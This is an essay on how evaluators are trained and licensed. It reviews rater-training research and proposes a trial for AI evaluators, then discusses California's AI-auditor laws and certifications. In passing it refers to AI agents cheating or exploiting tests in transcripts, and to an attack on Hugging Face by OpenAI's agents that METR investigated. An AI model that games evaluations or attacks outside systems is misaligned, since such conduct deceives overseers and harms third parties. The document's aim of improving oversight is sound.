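A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and weighs them together. Reviewers first judge whether each study's methods could have distorted its result. For randomised trials, many use RoB 2, a written protocol from the medical research organisation Cochrane. Reviewers answer its questions about five sources of bias, such as missing data, and rate the result as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

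*The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which four raters with substantial experience independently applied the tool to 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall verdict was only 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24) by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They agreed moderately about randomisation (0.45) but hardly at all about departures from the assigned treatment (0.04). Some of the difficulty came from new terminology and the wording of the questions, which better writing could fix, and some from the raters' poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter, which is harder to supply in a general guide.

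Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, then tested whether written instructions would improve agreement between raters, using 16 trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first practised on five of the trials, and their overall agreement was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The raters then wrote instructions for answering each of the tool's questions for this treatment and disease. With these instructions, agreement was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11.

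Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, found a similar improvement with PROBAST, a tool for studies that predict who will develop a disease. Six raters judged 20 studies using only the published guidance. They then had two training sessions, discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings and received a manual based on their joint decisions. After that, they judged 22 more.

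| Tool | Measure | Published guidance only | After practice, discussion and tailored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 | Fleiss' kappa | −0.15 (5 trials) | 0.11 (first 5 trials), 0.42 (other 11) |
| PROBAST | Gwet's AC₁ | 0.07 (20 studies) | 0.48 (22 studies) |

The gain for PROBAST was 0.405, with a 95% interval of 0.149 to 0.630. Readers shouldn't compare the two rows directly, because AC₁ estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. For two verdicts, AC₁ takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases flagged. Two evaluators who each flag 10 of 100 transcripts and agree on 90 have a kappa of 0.44. For the same verdicts,

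AC₁ = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88

so a mediocre result by one measure looks excellent by the other.

The PROBAST training helped less on questions that needed more judgement. Agreement on whether a study had defined and measured its outcome properly rose from 0.54 to 0.78. Agreement on the statistical analysis, which Kaiser and colleagues list among the parts requiring the most expertise, rose only from 0.10 to 0.29. Agreement on how studies had selected participants and measured predictors barely changed. For an AI evaluator, deciding whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests is probably more like answering the analysis questions.

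### Was it the document or the discussion?

In both studies, the raters helped make the decisions behind the new instructions, so it is unclear how much they gained from having the instructions and how much from the arguments that produced them. Giving the finished manual to newcomers would help separate the two, but neither study did this. Neither study had a comparison group that kept practising with only the published guidance, although Kaiser and colleagues call theirs a controlled experiment.

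The GRADE Working Group (2021) describes a study that comes closer to isolating the effect of the document. Reviewers used ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in studies that did not assign treatments at random. They first worked from the 53 pages of public guidance. They then received a shorter training document with simpler advice tailored to their topic, plus help with some advanced concepts. After a break of several weeks, they judged the same studies again, and their agreement on overall bias improved from "poor" to "fair". If the document was the main change, this is evidence that making a written protocol shorter and more specific can improve it. But some of the gain may have come from seeing the studies twice.

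The mean time per study also fell, from 168.5 minutes to 41, when raters used the tailored instructions for RoB 2. Practising and writing the instructions had taken about 40 hours. If that was the whole team's time, four raters who each saved about two hours per study would make it up after five studies. Practice alone probably explains part of the drop, since *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* reports that assessing one study with ROBINS-I took up to seven hours at first and three after repeated use.

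None of these studies shows that the raters became more accurate. Kaiser and colleagues had no independent answers and compared each rater with the group's consensus, which the rater had helped to form. They acknowledge that another group might calibrate itself differently and reach different verdicts on the same studies. Each team also tested its instructions on the topic it had written them for. Nobody checked whether learning to judge melanoma studies made anyone better at judging studies of heart disease.

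### Planting errors for peer reviewers to find

Peer reviewers advise journals on whether to publish a paper, work that resembles interpreting evaluation results. Researchers can test reviewers' accuracy by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned about 600 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to a day-long workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone received the journal's standard written guidance, so the untrained group in effect had only a protocol. The self-taught package contained five exercises and used the workshop's materials, including a CD-ROM on how to appraise trials. Workshop attendees also got the CD-ROM and written instructions, so the trial compared documents and exercises with and without a teacher.

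Each reviewer judged one paper before the training, another two to three months after it and a third about six months after it. All three papers described randomised trials, and each contained nine major planted errors. Editors also scored the quality of the reviews from 1 to 5.

| On the second paper | Guidance only | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, out of nine | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
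| Mean quality score | 2.56 | 2.85 | 2.72 |

The package did at least as well as the workshop and cost the journal less. It raised the quality score by an average of 0.29 points (95% interval 0.14 to 0.44), or about 0.4 standard deviations. This was below the 0.4 points that the team had set before the trial as the smallest gain that would matter to editors. Even the best group missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

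Most of the benefit had faded by the third paper, on which the trained groups found an average of 3.37 and 3.18 major errors, compared with 2.71 for the untrained group. After adjustment, these differences were no longer statistically significant. However, the group that received the package remained more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right recommendation for papers this bad. On the second paper, 92% of that group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%.

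That lasting effect is hard to interpret because the test included no good papers. Someone who had only become stricter would have scored better on it than someone who had learned to tell good papers from bad ones. A test for AI evaluators would have the same flaw if every transcript contained cheating or every deployment had ended badly.

Some reviewers also dropped out after the first review, and they had found fewer errors than those who continued. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some recipients of the package didn't return the second review because they hadn't used the package, which would make it look better than it was. They calculated that its effect on quality would no longer be statistically significant if the missing reviewers would have scored an average of 0.46 points lower than those who responded.

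In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed the kinds of error that reviewers in the same trial missed. Reviewers found biased randomisation most often. The team warned editors not to rely on reviewers to notice most major errors, especially those about a study's context. An AI evaluator could similarly spot a fault in the scoring but overlook that the test's users were nothing like those in deployment.

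### Adding a mentor

In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) report the trial closest to a comparison of a written protocol with supervised experience. Over four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive either the journal's written materials alone or the materials plus a mentor. Mentors were volunteers from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of a new reviewer's first three reviews, a mentor reviewed the same paper and discussed it with them by email or telephone.

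The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 on a five-point quality scale and the 22 others averaged 3.4, a difference of 0.1 (95% interval −0.4 to 0.6). Scores declined slightly over time in both groups, and mentoring made no clear difference to that trend.

This result casts doubt on the assumption that an experienced colleague will pass on good judgement. Mentoring may still help, since the interval extends to a gain of 0.6, larger than the gain that the *BMJ* team considered worthwhile on its own five-point scale. The mentoring was also light, with newcomers contacting their mentors an average of 2.6 times during their first three reviews. The researchers didn't train the mentors in how to teach or observe the conversations.

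The group without mentors also received more than a protocol. After each decision, the journal sent every reviewer the other reviewers' comments on that paper and the editor's letter. New reviewers could therefore compare their reviews with those of more experienced people without speaking to them. All the new reviewers had already published research, and all those who answered a later survey reported some earlier training or mentoring. A few conversations with mentors added little for people who already had documents, cases and written feedback. The trial didn't test how complete beginners would do with documents alone.

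Cochrane's 2023 systematic review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, found ten randomised trials and concluded that training may have little or no effect. It covers dialogue, such as workshops and mentoring, and one-way communication, such as checklists and videos. One small trial of 41 grant reviewers compared individual feedback on scoring with general information about scoring. Feedback improved the reviewers' agreement by 0.18 points more, but the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.50. Cochrane had low confidence in most of the evidence because the studies were small and may not have measured review quality well. These trials therefore give little reason to prefer either written protocols or supervised experience, and are mainly evidence against expecting much from a day's training.

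Newer programmes last longer, but researchers have tested them less rigorously. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) followed 55 trainees through two mentored reviews. Neither this study nor the 2026 study *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course* had an untrained comparison group, so trainees' progress could have come partly from practice or the attention they received.

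### Giving raters a common standard

Employers have similar trouble getting managers to rate staff consistently. The best-known remedy is frame-of-reference training, in which a trainer explains what good and poor performance look like on each dimension, such as handling complaints. Trainees then rate recorded examples and learn how their ratings compare with experts'. The method combines a rubric, examples, practice and feedback.

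In 1994 Woehr and Huffcutt combined the early experiments and put the average gain in accuracy at 0.83 standard deviations, which is large. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the method works, though better for some kinds of accuracy than others. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater distinguishes between people on a given dimension. That is encouraging for AI evaluators, who need to distinguish between systems as well as set the right overall level of strictness.

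These experiments usually define accuracy as agreement with expert ratings. They therefore show that trainers can teach the experts' standard within about one session, but not that the standard is correct.

Frame-of-reference training also does less well in some tests. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues with 21 physicians. Some of them attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos of students examining patients and discussed the scores. Four days later, their scores were stricter than those of the untrained physicians but no closer to an expert panel's. *Rater Training in Medical Education* covers another trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 44 surgeons to a short or an immersive course. The immersive group agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the short-course group 80%. That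 gain could be worthwhile, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because the trial was too small.

Simpler advice can help too. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* discusses training raters to observe, for example by taking notes or keeping a diary. It cites Woehr and Huffcutt's finding that this training improved the accuracy of ratings by an average of 0.77 standard deviations and the accuracy of observations by 0.49, though few researchers have studied the method. Any written protocol could include an instruction to take notes while reading a transcript.

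### Practice, feedback and explanation

Because frame-of-reference training combines several components, its success doesn't show which of them matter. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tried to separate their effects, using a more demanding comparison group than earlier researchers had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training's explanatory content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the comparison group.

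If this holds for AI evaluators, a study that measured only agreement between graders would favour a new rubric over practice with known answers, even though the practice would do more to make the graders accurate. The finding supports supervised experience insofar as a supervisor supplies practice and feedback, but a handbook could supply both too, for example by including 50 transcripts with planted exploits and printing the answers at the back.

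Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that essay raters rarely learn promptly whether a score was right, because preparing that feedback takes effort, and proposes a way to generate it automatically. Feedback is easier to prepare for AI evaluators when someone plants an exploit in a transcript, because that person already knows the correct grade.

Students have learned marking standards in a similar way. *Improving Students' Learning by Developing Their Understanding of Assessment Criteria and Processes* (2003), by Rust, Price and O'Donovan, describes a workshop in which business students marked sample assignments using written criteria, compared their marks in groups and heard tutors explain theirs. Those who took part did better on their own next assignment than those who didn't. The researchers concluded that the benefit might last and might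 transfer, though perhaps only to similar contexts. But attendance was voluntary, so those who came may have been more motivated. The researchers also based their comparison on the quality of the students' own work, not how accurately they marked. Similar training might therefore help AI evaluators write better reports without helping them interpret results.

Many of these studies are described simply as tests of "training", although the people in them received quite different things.

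| What participants received beyond the basic guidance | New written material | Practice and correction | Discussion | Someone senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 raters, 2022 | Yes | Comparison with fellow raters | Yes | No |
| PROBAST raters | Yes | Comparison with fellow raters | Yes | Two referees, for three disputes |
| *BMJ* package | Yes | Exercises done alone | No | No |
| *BMJ* workshop | Yes | Exercises in a group | Yes | Yes |
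| *Annals* mentoring | No | Comments on real reviews | Yes | Yes |

The time spent also varied, from a few emails to about 40 hours of preparation. The two groups with the clearest gains in agreement, the RoB 2 and PROBAST raters, spent many hours discussing cases with their peers and had little or no supervision from an experienced person correcting their work. A team of AI evaluators with no veteran to learn from could discuss cases in the same way.

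### Learning by comparing two cases

Few of these trials tested transfer to problems that look different from the training cases. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner did so in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999). Management students read two cases in which negotiators disagreed about the future and resolved the disagreement with a contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on what happens. One group had to compare the two cases, while the other analysed them separately.

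All the students then negotiated a new dispute in which a contingent contract would help. Those who had compared the cases used one nearly three times as often as those who had studied the same cases separately. Comparing two cases draws attention to what they share, whereas people who study one case at a time tend to remember its details, such as the goods for sale.

Later research suggests that the method works beyond negotiation. In *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (2013), Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn combined 57 experiments and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation over other ways of studying, many of which also used cases. The benefit varied with how people compared the cases and what the researchers tested afterwards.

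A handbook for AI evaluators could use this kind of comparison with little extra work. It might describe a coding agent that scored badly because the harness cut off its tool outputs and a medical assistant that scored badly because it refused to answer, then ask readers what the two cases have in common. Readers may work out that a low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability, which would give them a better chance of recognising the same problem in a robot or a translation system. STREAM's worked example of an easy test would probably also teach more if readers had to compare it with one from another field.

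The experiment supports learning from cases, but the students did not need a mentor to benefit from the comparison. It tested whether people would apply a useful principle to a new problem. Extrapolation also requires an evaluator to notice when a familiar principle no longer applies.

### A direct trial for AI evaluators

A trial could compare three ways of preparing new evaluators. One group would study a written protocol. A second would judge practice cases without seeing the protocol, and an experienced evaluator would correct each judgement. A third would get both the protocol and the corrected practice. All three should spend the same amount of time, perhaps 20 hours, or the third group could do better only because it had studied longer.

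The *BMJ* trial and McCusker and Hauenstein's results suggest adding a fourth group that gets the protocol and the same practice cases, but printed answers instead of a supervisor. If this group did as well as the one with a protocol and a supervisor, evaluators would need cases and feedback but not a supervisor. That would be useful to know because experienced evaluators are scarce and answer sheets are easy to copy.

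The researchers would need at least a dozen supervisors, because a trial with only one would test that person's teaching as much as supervision in general. They should also record the sessions so that, if the result is disappointing, they can check whether mentoring itself didn't help or the mentors just said little. Houry and colleagues couldn't check this.

For the final test, participants would get evaluation results, selected transcripts and a description of a deployment that the evaluation did not cover. They would predict whether the deployment met a standard fixed in advance and say how confident they were. About half of the test deployments should resemble the practice cases, and half should come from fields that none of the groups had studied. Some deployments must have met the standard, so that participants can't score well just by always predicting failure. Participants should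 take a second test six months later, because the effects of training may fade, as they did at the *BMJ*.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials in which some people have access to an AI system and others don't, but several of its warnings also apply to trials of evaluator training. Participants may use AI models without permission, members of different groups may influence one another, and a model may change during the study. For example, an evaluator in the protocol group who asked a chatbot to check each practice judgement would no longer be learning from the protocol alone.

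### How many evaluators the trial would need

Suppose that one group's predictions are right 60% of the time and another's 70%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of correct judgement. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates,

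n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

One can't collect these by asking 18 people for 20 judgements each, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. A good evaluator is right more often than a poor one, so the twentieth answer from one person adds less information than a first answer from someone new. The intraclass correlation measures this. A value of 0.1 means that lasting differences between evaluators account for a tenth of the variation in whether judgements are correct. With 20 cases per evaluator, the number of judgements has to increase by a factor of

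1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

which is the same correction that applies to families of similar test prompts. The trial then needs about 1,024 judgements per arm, or 52 evaluators with 20 cases each. Three arms would require 156 evaluators and four would require 208.

Giving each person more cases helps only up to a point.

| Cases per evaluator | Evaluators per arm | Judgements per arm |
|---|---|---|
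| 5 | 99 | 495 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 42 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 39 | 3,900 |

The trial would need at least 36 evaluators per arm, however many cases each one judged, because it has to average out the differences between evaluators. If the correlation were 0.2 rather than the value assumed, the trial would need 85 evaluators per arm with 20 cases each, so the researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot first.

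Smaller trials can reliably detect only large effects. A trial with 23 evaluators per arm, about as many as in the mentoring trial, and 20 cases per evaluator would have 80% power only for gaps of about 15 percentage points or more. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against a 10-point benefit.

Some of the more interesting questions require larger trials. Researchers would need 68 evaluators per arm to detect a ten-point gap on the ten unfamiliar deployments alone. They would need 181 per arm to detect an improvement from 70% accuracy with the better method alone to 75% with both. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-positive threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which would raise the basic figure from 52 to 87.

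These numbers are also valid only if sharing a supervisor doesn't make trainees more alike. If four trainees share one supervisor's blind spots, they provide less information than four who learned from different supervisors, and the supervised arms would have to be larger.

Few organisations employ 52 evaluators, let alone 156 beginners. Several government institutes could pool their recruits, or researchers could enrol graduate students and software engineers who have never evaluated a model. These participants would be suitable for a trial of how beginners learn, but the result might not apply to people with years of experience in other kinds of testing.

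### Finding deployments with known outcomes

Recruiting evaluators would be expensive, but finding the test cases would be harder. The researchers would need records of both evaluation results and outcomes from past deployments, just as anyone building a formula of Meehl's kind would. Companies often keep these records confidential.

Serious failures are also rare. If one deployment in 20 goes badly wrong, researchers would have to follow about 1,000 to collect 50 failures. A random sample of deployments would also make a poor test, because an evaluator who approved every one would be right 95% of the time. Researchers would have to include a higher proportion of failures than occurs in practice and tell participants they had done so. They should then report accuracy separately for deployments that failed and those that succeeded.

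Evaluators' warnings also distort the records, because companies may respond by cancelling a deployment or adding safeguards. The best-known failures are poor test cases too, because participants may have read about them in the news.

The number of deployments matters as well as the number of evaluators. If all the participants judged the same 20 deployments, the trial could show convincingly which group did better on those 20 but provide little evidence about others. Researchers could instead collect 100 deployments and give each participant a random 20. About ten people in an arm of 52 evaluators would then judge each deployment, and the analysis could allow for some deployments being harder than others.

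A more practical trial would use small pilots to produce the outcomes that participants try to predict. For example, participants could see an assistant's benchmark results and predict whether it would handle at least 80% of a clinic's scheduling requests without correction during one month. Researchers would learn the answer quickly, and the clinic could stop the pilot if something went wrong. Companies may also have suitable internal records, such as OpenAI's figures on how many research assignments its agents finish without help. Pilots would test predictions of ordinary performance much better than predictions of rare disasters, because a month without a disaster is only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

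Researchers could run a trial of grading much sooner. They could plant exploits in half of the transcripts, so the correct grades are known from the start, and draw some of the test transcripts from a kind of task nobody had practised. On the same assumptions, with 50 transcripts per person, 42 beginners per arm would be enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. The trial would show how people learn to recognise cheating in a transcript, but not whether they can predict how the model will behave in a clinic.

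## How evaluators are trained and licensed now

Governments and employers can't wait for a trial of evaluator training before deciding who may evaluate AI. In 2026 they rely mostly on credentials, written procedures and rules about independence. These requirements reflect what institutions believe makes a good evaluator, or what they can check easily. They aren't evidence that people who meet them judge results well, and nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

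### California's registry of auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about organisations that assess AI systems on behalf of others. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Most AI evaluation, including METR's measurements of time horizons, is probably outside this definition unless state law comes to require it.

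To register, auditors list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. The state publishes this information, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors don't need to hold any certification, pass an exam or judge a practice case.

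The law does require the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, but it lets the auditing firm decide whether they do. A collective standard makes sense because few people understand both hacking and medicine, but a firm could meet it by adding a clinician who never reads a transcript. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may adopt further competence standards, which could include a test.

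An earlier draft of the law would have required auditors to list the types of AI system they were "qualified to audit", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The enacted law doesn't require this. That is a pity, because an auditor who is good at judging coding agents may be poor at judging medical assistants, and a client reading the registry would want to know which systems an auditor is qualified to judge.

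Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's rules on independence and competence. To get a licence in California, accountants must pass an exam and complete at least a year of supervised work. Firms that audit accounts must have another firm review a sample of their work every three years. This is the most demanding route into AI auditing that the law recognises, but the supervised work will mostly have been accounting. That experience may be good preparation for checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures, though it is much less relevant to deciding whether a low benchmark score came from the model or the harness.

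### Verification organisations

The second law creates a voluntary tier above the registry. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with "sufficient technical expertise", but it has not yet defined "sufficient". It originally had until January 2028 to publish its criteria. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

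An earlier draft of this law came closer to testing extrapolation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version, under which a state commission would have considered whether an organisation could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, given its intended purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, and the people it affects. The enacted law mentions only a general ability to assess risks. That may be more realistic, since nobody has a reliable way to verify that a system's risk will stay low. But legislators also dropped voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

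Neither law requires companies to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. Companies therefore have a reason to commission an audit, but not necessarily to choose the auditor most likely to find problems.

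The rules may soon become stricter. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that the agency had developed with four outside experts. They include mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The governor's announcement does not propose testing evaluators on cases, though a licensing body could decide to do so. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

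Some of the experts argue that credentialed auditors for catastrophic risks will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms too. That is plausible for contracts, access and reporting rules, which an institution can reuse. An evaluator's judgement may not carry over so easily, because working with AI agents that hack teaches an evaluator little about how a companion chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

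### Other standards and certificates

People were trying to make AI auditing a profession before California acted. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certification programme. Shea Brown, who helped launch it, thought the debate about standards overlooked the people who would have to apply them.

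Brown and his colleagues also wanted auditors to look at how people use a system. Semafor's example is UnitedHealthcare, which allegedly pressured staff to strictly follow an algorithm in deciding when to cut off critically ill patients' care, although the algorithm was only supposed to be a guideline. An auditor who checked only the algorithm's accuracy would have missed this.

At an October 2024 workshop, OpenAI's red-teaming lead, Lama Ahmad, said there was no clear framework for telling which outside evaluators were trustworthy and in which areas, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point in opposing AB 1405. It argued that a registry of auditors was premature without objective standards for judging them and would breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. The Chamber was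 right that standards were missing, but a public registry could help produce them by letting outsiders compare auditors' procedures for the first time.

Formal certification comes closer to testing performance. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes companies use to control their use of AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certification bodies, which requires a competent person to watch new auditors conduct an audit and the body to observe its auditors again from time to time. The observer sees how auditors examine a company's processes, but not how they interpret a model's test results, and has no answer key to check their conclusions against.

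ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, began offering a certificate in AI auditing in 2025. Candidates need an existing auditing qualification and must pass a multiple-choice exam. In September 2025 the UK government announced plans for a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, as steps towards professional certification. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard on independence, access and transparency, but meeting it does not ensure that an evaluator interprets results correctly.

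| Scheme | Knowledge of documents | Experience of cases | Performance on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registration | Written procedure, no exam | Not required | Not tested |
| SB 813 designation | Criteria not yet written | Criteria not yet written | Criteria not yet written |
| California accountancy licence | Exam | At least a year, mostly in accounting | Another firm reviews a sample of audits |
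| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification body sets criteria | Certification body sets criteria | Someone observes audits |
| ISACA certificate | Exam | Through an earlier auditing qualification | Not tested |

A licensing body could test grading quite cheaply by giving candidates transcripts, some with planted exploits, and passing everyone who graded at least 80% correctly. The test would have to be fairly long. With 20 independent transcripts, about 12% of candidates whose true accuracy was 65% would pass by luck, and about 17% of those whose true accuracy was 85% would fail. With 100 transcripts, almost none of the weaker candidates would pass and about 7% of the stronger ones would fail. The examiners would also need new transcripts regularly, because candidates would share the old ones.

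They could also test part of interpretation, for example by breaking a harness on purpose and asking candidates to explain the low score. They would struggle to find extrapolation questions with known answers.

### Courses and apprenticeships

Existing courses give people practice mostly in building and running evaluations. ARENA, a London bootcamp for people who want to work on technical AI safety, publishes its teaching materials online. In its unit on evaluations, participants write a threat model (an account of how a system could cause harm) and turn it into multiple-choice questions. They use a language model to generate more questions and filter them with a rubric. They then run the test with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and build a simple agent.

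Participants work in pairs, with teaching assistants to help. They find out quickly when their code fails or a question is ambiguous, but this feedback doesn't tell them whether they have interpreted a result correctly. A course could teach interpretation by giving participants old results that later work overturned, such as SWE-bench Verified scores from before OpenAI's audit, and asking what they would have concluded.

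MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, resembles an apprenticeship. It pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about three months, and some of these researchers work on evaluations. What participants learn depends heavily on the mentor and project. For example, someone who spends the three months designing a benchmark for deception may get no practice deciding whether a company should release a model.

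Both programmes have published reports on their participants, based on surveys, the jobs participants later got and, at MATS, mentors' ratings of the people they supervised. Neither programme appears to have tested whether graduates interpret unfamiliar evaluation results better than similar people who didn't attend. Jobs are weak evidence of good judgement, because an employer who believes in apprenticeship will hire apprentices whether or not they judge well. Both programmes also turn away most applicants, and the people they accept might have become good evaluators anyway.

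Evaluation organisations seem to have published much more about how they read transcripts than about how new staff learn to read them. They could collect useful data on this learning with very little extra work. METR, for example, already has several people review each suspicious run. If newcomers recorded their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, an organisation could measure how quickly they came to agree with their colleagues. Including some runs with planted exploits would also show whether they were becoming more accurate.

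### Scale, accountability and shared blind spots

Outsiders can read written procedures and object to them, an advantage that doesn't depend on how well the procedures teach. If an auditor's published procedure counts 100 linked red-teaming probes as 100 independent trials, a competitor or a journalist can point out the mistake, but they wouldn't know about it if a mentor taught it in conversation. AB 1405 weakens this advantage by letting auditors redact trade secrets from their procedures, though they must still describe in each audit report what they couldn't assess.

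Documents are also much easier to spread than experience. Suppose a country has ten experienced evaluators, each of whom can train two newcomers a year. If the newcomers start training others as soon as they finish, there will be 270 evaluators after three years. If they first need two more years of experience, there will be 70. But in the faster programme, only 60 of the 260 newcomers would have learned from one of the original ten, and the rest from people with at most two years' experience after training. Collins's laser builders learned nothing useful from intermediaries who had never built a laser, and a newly trained evaluator may not have much more to pass on.

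Evaluators who learn from the same person may also miss the same things, which makes a second opinion less useful. If each of two evaluators misses a share m of cheating runs, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two readers each miss 30% of problems and their misses are unrelated, 9% of problems will be missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 20%, and if one reader has learned all the other's habits, the second reader catches nothing that the first one missed. An organisation can reduce the correlation by recruiting people who trained elsewhere, or by having a rival group reread some of its transcripts.

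Documents can spread blind spots even further than mentors can, because a mistake in a mandatory national standard would affect every auditor in the country rather than a few trainees. Someone who finds the mistake can also correct it for everyone at once. That only helps if somebody is looking for mistakes and the people who maintain the standard respond quickly, and most standards bodies currently meet less often than AI models change.

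Ties to developers are probably the more serious problem with apprenticeship, because the best place to get experience with frontier models is at the companies that make them or at an evaluator that depends on those companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying as a result, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A newcomer who learns from colleagues how to word a report tactfully may not notice which findings have been left out for the sake of tact.

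METR received material support from OpenAI when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, which might have been more likely to overlook behaviour it shares with other models in that family. METR's report was hardly flattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the credits made METR lenient, but an outsider who suspected leniency would find it hard to check.

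AB 1405 addresses some of these ties. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. A firm also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of that company in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This last rule excludes the people who know the system best, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for independence.

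Keeping a distance from developers can make evaluators less effective in other ways. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, audited a model for Anthropic. To stay impartial, the auditors revealed little about their approach. According to Semafor, Anthropic concluded after seeing the results that sharing more information beforehand would have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour. Evaluators can get much of what they need to know about a model's training and monitoring only from its developer.

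Several proposals would loosen the financial tie without reducing access. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. California's experts want the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a September letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access their own safety staff have. Using several groups would also help with blind spots, as long as they hadn't all trained in the same place.

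The usual objection to written requirements is that organisations will do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that companies will run tests mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Jefferson Public Radio reports both views.

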